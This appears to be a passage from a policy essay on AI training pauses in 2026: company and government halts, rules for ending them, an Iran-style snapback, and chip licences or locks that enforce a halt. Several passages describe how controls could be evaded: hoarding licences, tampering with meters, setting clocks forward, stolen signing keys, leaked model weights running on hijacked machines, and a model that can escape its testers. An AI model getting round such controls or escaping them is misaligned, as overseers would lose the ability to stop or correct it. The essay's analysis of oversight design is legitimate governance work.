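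Mowshowitz objected that nobody could meet that condition, because a model needs the same skill to find and repair software flaws that an attacker would use to find and exploit them. Anthropic could stop trying to block such requests or remove much of the model's ability to write code, but in his view it could not separate the two uses finely enough to satisfy the government. He added that other models still on the market could easily find the same weaknesses, so keeping Fable 5 offline did little to protect anyone.

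The first objection depends on what "fixed" means. If it means that no user can ever get round the safeguards, Mowshowitz is probably right. But if it means that Anthropic has made the known method much harder to use, the company could meet that standard and outside testers could check. Officials who want a condition-based restriction to end should therefore write down the test, such as a maximum failure rate, before they impose the restriction, so that the developer knows what to work towards.

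Customers had access to Fable 5 again by 31 August, since Anthropic referred that day to people using it. Its return does not prove Mowshowitz wrong, because a government can also relax or reinterpret its own condition, which here would not have required a vote by any legislature.

A ban on deployment also creates opponents faster than a ban on training. Fable 5's users lost a tool they already had, and Anthropic's staff were in Washington by the following Monday. People who might benefit from a model that hasn't been trained yet don't know what they are missing, so a restriction on training is more likely to last with only the companies objecting.

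### Anthropic's delays in November

Amodei had been preparing his argument for a slowdown since September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thought this had changed, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. This conflicts with Belrose's view that a halt leaves safety researchers with too little to study. If Amodei is right about today's models, a council could learn a good deal in 90 days without allowing any new training.

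In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The essay also announced delays at Anthropic, none of which followed a particular incident.

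*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff from building stronger models to safety work. January is the earliest start date, so the delay has a minimum length, like the pause of "at least 6 months" in the 2023 open letter, but Anthropic can decide for itself when the delay ends.

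Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause has a condition for ending but no end date.

Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The measure does not restrict training or release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes it as an experiment and a first step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human guidance. The wait works like a permissive default, because Anthropic may start using the model in this research on day 15 unless someone at the company decides otherwise, even if the company has learned nothing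 during the wait.

Amodei proposes a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own. The government could also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

These two proposals would have different defaults. The wait would end on a known date, but a block would continue until the company had improved its safeguards. Together they could work like the US rule on drug trials, which lets a trial begin after 30 days unless the regulator stops it. They could also be much stricter if the company needed the regulator's approval at the end of the wait, so an AI law would have to specify whether approval is required.

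### What critics say about pacing

Critics of Amodei's September plan focused on who would enforce it. Under the plan, outside evaluators would work inside each AI company, with much the same access as employees, and check that it kept its promises. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also doubted that the evaluators could stay independent. He argued that paying them as much as Anthropic's staff would take money from funders with a large stake in the company, while evaluators who earned far less would eventually apply for jobs there.

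Karpf complained more broadly that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He believed Amodei's concern was sincere but noted that it had not led Amodei to delay the company's stock market debut. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, was more sceptical. When Anthropic suggested an international mechanism for slowing AI, he told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

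The November essay partly answers Karpf's objection. It calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, so a company could not simply withdraw. But Anthropic's delays so far are voluntary. They began 11 days after its shares started trading, in an offering that raised $81 billion, so they cost it less than a delay before the sale might have. Moving 100 skilled people off their usual work is still expensive, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors by slowing down.

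Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Neither company's pauses met that description. The 14-day wait comes closer, because its intended length is known in advance and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic could report whether the company kept to it.

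### What a company's own pause can show about a binding halt

| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | When it was to end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, June | Deployment of two Anthropic models | When Anthropic fixed a weakness | Fable 5 back by 31 August |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Not announced in advance | Resumed after two weeks |
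| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run | When it had more evidence of alignment | Unclear whether the run has begun |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | When monitoring or review was ready | Mostly resumed after several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | When it was confident in its safeguards | Resumed after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | January at the earliest | Still delayed in early December |
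| Anthropic, November | General release of new advanced models | When safeguards had kept up | Still paused in early December |

The training pauses that have ended fit the pattern of the older moratoria, in which people went back to work once they knew the new rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both restarted within weeks, under tighter monitoring and stronger isolation, while the Swiss government and the International Whaling Commission failed to finish their rules in a decade or more. The companies did not need anyone else to accept their rules, and they wanted to resume training. A council would need others to accept its rules, and some of its members might not want training to resume.

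These pauses don't show which default is better, because a default matters only when a vote is deadlocked. Each company was able to reach a decision, though its staff may have disagreed fiercely in private.

These pauses were also too short to show whether restrictions become entrenched or how much overhang a long halt creates. If AI methods improve threefold a year, 11 days of progress makes the same chips only about 3% more effective. Research on methods may not have slowed, because much of the companies' other work continued.

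OpenAI decided in August that its new safeguards were good enough to resume, but by late September another incident had led it to stop again, so the quick restarts don't show that the danger had passed quickly. A defender of the company could reply that the system worked as it should, because staff noticed a fault and stopped before anyone came to serious harm. Only an independent investigator with access to the evidence from August could say whether OpenAI had resumed too early.

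Companies could probably also bear a binding halt for longer than these short pauses suggest. A company that stops alone falls further behind its competitors every day, which is the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise to halt. Altman told staff in September that he was interested in coordinating a pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be hard to reach. If a government stopped all the companies at once, each would lose income but not fall behind the others, so it would have less reason to resume quickly. That holds only while the companies trust that nobody is cheating, and OpenAI's three-week silence in October shows how easily a company could resume without its rivals knowing.

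## Rules between full permission and full restriction

Even if a halt covers every company and nobody cheats, a drafter can choose a rule between letting all training resume on day 91 and keeping the whole halt in place. Such rules can change how much training resumes, how soon, or who decides. Suppose the council's 90-day halt bans any training run larger than the largest one completed before it, and the council never again gets ten votes for anything. Five of these rules would then have these results.

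| Rule | Day 91 | Day 121 | Day 361 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to licensing | Companies may apply to train | Approved runs only | Approved runs only |
| Ceiling that doubles every 90 days | Runs up to twice the old limit | Up to twice | Up to 16 times |
| One automatic 30-day extension | Halt continues | Training may resume | No limit |
| Restrictive default that turns permissive after three more periods | Halt continues | Halt continues | Training may resume |
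| Stated test, outside judge and final date | Halt continues unless the judge finds the test met | Same as day 91 | Training may resume unless the judge has found that the danger remains |

### Licences and rising ceilings

Licensing mainly guards against resuming too early. Even if the council fails to extend the halt, a regulator can still refuse a dangerous training run. Licensing also makes a needless halt less likely to last too long, because a company with good evidence has to persuade one regulator instead of ten council members.

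Licensing fails if nobody has built the regulator by day 91, and the Swiss and whaling moratoria show how long replacement rules can take. A council that cannot agree on a renewal is unlikely to agree on a licensing system in the same week, so it would have to adopt the halt and the system together on day one. The system also needs a rule for applications the regulator doesn't answer, as would Amodei's proposed wait. Treating silence as approval, as the US does for drug trials, relies on the regulator reading every application in time, while treating it as refusal lets the regulator continue the halt by being slow.

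A rising ceiling on training computation limits the size of a mistake. If the halt ended outright, a company with enough chips might train a model with ten times the computation of any before it. Under this ceiling, its next model could use only twice as much, so testers would see a slightly stronger model before anyone built a much stronger one. But the ceiling rises automatically, and a deadlocked council could not stop the next step even if the last model had done badly in its tests. The drafter could make each step depend on clean test results, which would turn every step into a small condition-based halt.

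A ceiling also becomes more permissive when nobody changes it, because training methods improve. By day 361 a company could use 16 times the computation, and if methods had become three times better over the year, its largest run would be nearly 50 times larger in effect. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit. The panel would adjust it when a new model matched earlier results on a broad set of tests with less computation, though they don't specify which tests to use. If the panel can't agree, the old limit stays and restricts companies less as methods improve.

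### Extra time and final dates

A single automatic extension helps keep a halt from ending by accident. Two supporters may miss the meeting on day 90, or testers may need another week. Thirty more days give them time, and if the halt was needless, the companies lose only a month. The extension does not help if six members firmly oppose renewal, since they will still oppose it on day 120. Members may also treat day 120 as the real deadline and put off their work until then.

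The extension should apply unless the council has passed a motion to renew or end the halt. If it applies only when the council has not voted, opponents can call a quick vote on renewal, defeat it and let the halt end at once.

A restrictive default that later turns permissive limits entrenchment. Suppose the danger has passed by day 90, but each justified lifting vote fails 95% of the time. With no final date, the halt lasts 19 needless periods on average, or nearly five years, on the assumptions of the break-even rule. If it can continue automatically only three times, the average is

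0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ ≈ 2.7 periods,

which is about eight months.

This works badly when the danger outlasts the schedule, because on day 361 six members could end the halt even if no one had learned much. Companies that know the date also have less reason to reveal their test results as it approaches, because an early vote to lift the halt would gain them only the remaining days.

A stated test with an outside judge takes the decision away from the deadlocked council. For example, the test could require that outside testers can no longer reproduce the escape. A three-person panel could then decide by majority whether the company had met it, and lifting the halt would not require ten votes. But a test this narrow would miss any danger the council did not know about at the start, and both sides would fight over who sat on the panel.

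The rule sets a final date in case the judge never reports. That date should not apply if the judge reports that the model can still escape, because otherwise a company that had failed the test could wait for the date and then train. A company might also obstruct the testers so that the judge had nothing to report, so the rule would have to treat a refusal of access as a failed test.

### Letting training resume with a way to stop it again

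A council could also let training resume and make it easy to reimpose the halt. The main precedent is the "snapback" in the Iran nuclear deal. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six other countries to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Under UN Security Council Resolution 2231, once a participant had notified the Security Council of a serious breach, the Security Council had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If the draft failed, the old sanctions came back automatically (UN News, 2025).

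Countries that want UN sanctions normally have to win a Security Council vote. The snapback in the Iran nuclear deal deliberately put that burden on the countries that wanted sanctions to stay lifted. This "reverse veto" allowed the United States, Britain or France to restore the sanctions alone, by vetoing a resolution to keep them lifted.

The process ran its full course in 2025:

- On 28 August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council that Iran had violated the deal.
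- On 19 September, the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, which South Korea had introduced as that month's president. It failed with four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions, as Massoud (2025) reports in *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*.
- On 26 September, Russia and China proposed a delay until 18 April 2026, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The count was again four to nine with two abstentions, as FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors pressure on Iran, reported.
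- On 28 September, the sanctions returned.

The default probably decided the result. Nine members opposed further relief, exactly the number needed to adopt new sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed them.

Governments then disagreed over whether the sanctions had legally returned. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that Russia had already told the Council on 19 September that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" for the snapback. On 18 October, the day Resolution 2231 was due to end, Iran, Russia and China told the UN that it had expired and that the European request had been invalid. Iran also moved to suspend a recent agreement with the UN's nuclear inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A halt on AI training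 could likewise be formally reinstated while the governments that host the companies refused to enforce it and sent the inspectors home.

An earlier attempt to trigger the snapback failed because of a dispute over who could start it. The United States tried in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members denied that it had the right, and the Council took no action.

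On the 15-member council, a snapback would let training resume on day 91. Any member could then give notice of a serious danger, and the halt would return 30 days later unless ten members voted to keep training lawful. Six members could therefore bring back the halt, while an ordinary new halt needs ten. A snapback is fast enough to reduce the harm from a mistaken expiry, but the six to nine members who had just lost the renewal vote could give notice on day 91 without any new evidence. The permissive default would then amount to a restrictive one with a 30-day gap. The rule could prevent this by requiring new evidence confirmed by outside testers.

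If the right to use a snapback expires, its holders can feel pressure to use it before the deadline. Under the 2015 deal, the Council was to stop considering Iran's nuclear programme on 18 October 2025, which Security Council Report (2025) calls "termination day". The Europeans would have lost the power to start the snapback process on that date, and they started it seven weeks before. A member of an AI council facing a similar deadline might vote to restore a halt on weak evidence because it could not do so later.

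### When the model already exists

Snapback brings back the old rules but cannot undo what happened while they were lifted. UN inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% in June 2025, and reinstating sanctions did not remove any of it. Similarly, if a company started a training run on day 91 and finished it before the halt came back, a ban on training would not apply to the finished model.

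In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Peter Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish the power to restrict training from the power to restrict inference (running a finished model). (Peter Barnett is not the Barnett who forecast an indefinite pause.) They argue that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control inference, and restrictions on training matter less. They also want control over post-training, in which developers adapt a finished model. A council that relied on reimposition would need all three powers, and the company would have to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in the meantime.

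If the weights have leaked, reimposing restrictions may achieve very little. Barnett and colleagues consider how authorities might shut down a model that was running without permission. If the model is running only in a few data centers, officials can find them and switch them off, which is technically simple. If copies are running on personal computers or on machines that hackers control, finding them all could be impossible. The remaining options would include cutting power to parts of the electrical grid or damaging electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and it is unclear whether even these would work.

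A snapback suits dangers that appear during a long training run, while the developer can still stop it. Its 30-day notice is slow for this purpose, since OpenAI's Astra went from a warning about its hacking abilities to release within five weeks. The rule could instead require the run to stop as soon as a member gave notice and allow it to resume only after a vote. A false alarm would then delay the company's run by up to a month, which is a strong reason to limit who can give notice and on what evidence.

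### How a chip could carry out a default

A government can reimpose a halt only as fast as it can make data centers comply, so some researchers would build the restriction into the chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a simple design for offline licensing. A regulator issues a licence for each chip, a small file that identifies the chip, has its own serial number and allows a set amount of work. The regulator signs the file with a secret digital key so that the chip can verify that it is genuine. The chip counts down the allowance as it works. At zero, it checks for another licence and stops computing if there is none.

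Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, the basic steps of a chip's operation. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a chip would use that up in just under a week. If owners held no spare licences, a regulator could halt all the chips within about a week by issuing no new licences.

A chip licence that expires builds a restrictive default into the hardware, because the chip stops unless somebody renews the licence. A lock that expires would make the default permissive, because the chip would run normally until it received a signed order to stop, and would run again after the order's end date unless it received a signed extension.

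| | Licence that expires | Lock that expires |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody signs anything | Chip stops | Chip runs again |
| Owner disconnects the chip | It stops when its licences run out | It runs again on the expiry date |
| How an owner might cheat | Hoard licences or tamper with the meter | Block the extension or set the clock forward |
| What a thief could do with the signing key | Train during a halt | Lock other people's chips |

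Restrictive defaults are easier to build into chips than permissive ones, whatever the legal or moral merits of each. An owner who wants to train has reason to fetch a new licence, but not to fetch an extension of a lock.

A council that preferred a permissive default could use licences by ordering the regulator to issue them again from day 91 unless the council renewed the halt. The regulator could then prolong the halt by issuing them late, either because it was slow or because its head disagreed with the result. For chips with reliable clocks, the regulator could instead sign licences in advance that became valid only on day 91. But if the council renewed the halt, it would have to cancel licences that companies already held, and a disconnected chip would not receive the cancellation.

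Petrie's licences also switch a whole chip on or off, so withholding all of them would shut down models people already use as well as new training. A regulator could keep licensing data centers that only run finished models, but inspectors would have to check that nobody was training there. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version, in which a chip may keep running at reduced capacity after its licence expires.

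Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a bolder proposal in *d/acc* (2025). Large-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip and would keep running only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Buterin wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. He would turn to this only if legal liability for harm proved too weak.

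The signatures would apply to every device at once, so nobody could authorise one country's chips while stopping another's. Buterin thought this would make it hard to exempt armed forces, which he considered the most likely source of an AI disaster. The bodies also could not stop only the dangerous runs, so a council split over one type of model would have to choose between stopping nearly all large-scale AI and stopping none of it.

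### Chips that follow more detailed rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let a council be more selective. Each AI chip would have a second processor, inside a tamper-resistant case, that checked the chip's work against a set of rules. The chip could then refuse to train a model above some size unless the model had passed safety checks, but continue with other work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that major governments sign the rules jointly and that each set last for a limited time, such as three months.

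Suppose five governments have signed rules that contain a 90-day halt. On day 90, their options would be as follows:

- If all five sign new rules, training can resume on whatever terms they contain.
- If they disagree but three sign an extension, the halt continues.
- If neither happens, the chips lock completely or fall back to basic rules that allow only small computations.

The third outcome would stop far more than training, so every government would have a reason to sign something. But a harsh fallback also gives bargaining power to whoever is willing to let it happen, as in Romer and Rosenthal's referendums. Aarne and Petrie point out that if there were only three governments, any two could refuse an extension until the third gave them what they wanted. A government that had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips would be in the strongest position, because its refusal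 to sign would disable everyone else's chips but not its own.

Making extensions easier creates a different risk. If one signature is enough, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for a few of its own data centers. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest recording every signature in sequence so that a government cannot sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

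They also describe a ratchet, under which rules can become looser but never tighter. It could be used to create a rising ceiling, where the first rules ban almost all large computations and later ones add exceptions for kinds of work that people have shown to be safe. Chip owners would not have to fear new restrictions, but the governments could not withdraw an exception that proved dangerous, or force owners to install a repair if someone found a flaw in the locks.

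### What a government could use today

Barnett and colleagues graded the tools for a halt by technical readiness in July 2025. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that a tool needs significant further work, and "low" that no working prototype exists.

| Readiness | Some of the tools |
|---|---|
| High | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, restricting use at the data center, limiting the release of model weights |
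| Medium | Deciding which data centers to monitor, securing model weights, monitoring AI research |
| Low | Chips that verify their own location or limit their own use, software monitoring, controls on consumer computers |

If a government ordered a halt now, it would have to rely mostly on inspectors and switches at data centers. On day 91, somebody would have to order the switches turned back on or withdraw the inspectors, and the law would have to specify who does so if the council is deadlocked.

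Barnett and colleagues also consider a halt on making new AI chips, which only a few dozen advanced factories can produce. Rival governments could check compliance with this halt more easily than they could check what each other's chips were computing, and it would slow the growth of the overhang. Existing chips would keep running, so this halt alone could not stop a dangerous training run next week. Barnett and colleagues call the ideas in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* "relatively nascent" in their online presentation of it, and their grades are best estimates.

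Location checks have advanced since then. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated one on Nvidia's H100 chips. It measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. An inspector can use such a check to learn where a chip is, but not what it is computing.

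Expiring licences may not need new hardware. Petrie judged from public documents that the H100 already had the main security features. He estimated that engineers could build a basic version of the licensing system in three months and a sturdier one in six. Owners could then add it to existing chips by updating the firmware, the chips' built-in software. An attacker with physical access could still defeat it, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips would be hard. No government appears to have required such licences for AI chips.

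The US Congress is considering a more modest step, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some means of showing whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose this requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that periodic inspections could satisfy it, even though owners might move hidden chips before an inspector came. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defense law.

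The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

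Even if the bill passes, it would do little to help enforce a training halt. It would check where chips are without giving anyone the power to stop them, and it covers exported chips, not those in the American data centers where OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their training.

### Outages, stolen keys and uncovered chips

Any chip that needs regular permission can stop because of a technical fault. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each of Buterin's three bodies independently fails to sign in one week out of 1,000. If the chips need all three signatures, the chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year is

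1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14%.

If any two signatures were enough, the chance would fall to about 1 in 6,400. But then no single body could stop the chips in an emergency, and a thief would need only two keys to keep them running. Making each signature last two weeks would give engineers more time to repair a fault, though a halt could also take two weeks to begin.

Keys can be stolen, but a government could also pressure the officials who hold them, either to keep signing during an emergency or to withhold a signature in a trade dispute. Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each licence. This protects against one dishonest signer, but it makes wrongful refusals more likely if all of them must agree.

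Owners could also prepare for a halt by saving licences. A company that had saved 13 of Petrie's weekly licences could train through almost all of the 90 days. Petrie proposes that the regulator check that a company has used its old licences before issuing more. The regulator would have to do this from the start, because it could not recover licences from disconnected chips once the council had ordered a halt.

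Chips outside the system are the hardest problem. Some have been smuggled. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Many more are legal but predate any licensing scheme. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had a lock from the start of such a period, chips without one would supply only a tenth of the total by the end. But that tenth would equal all the computing power the world had when the scheme began, which was enough to train the most advanced models of that time. Better methods would since have made it more effective.
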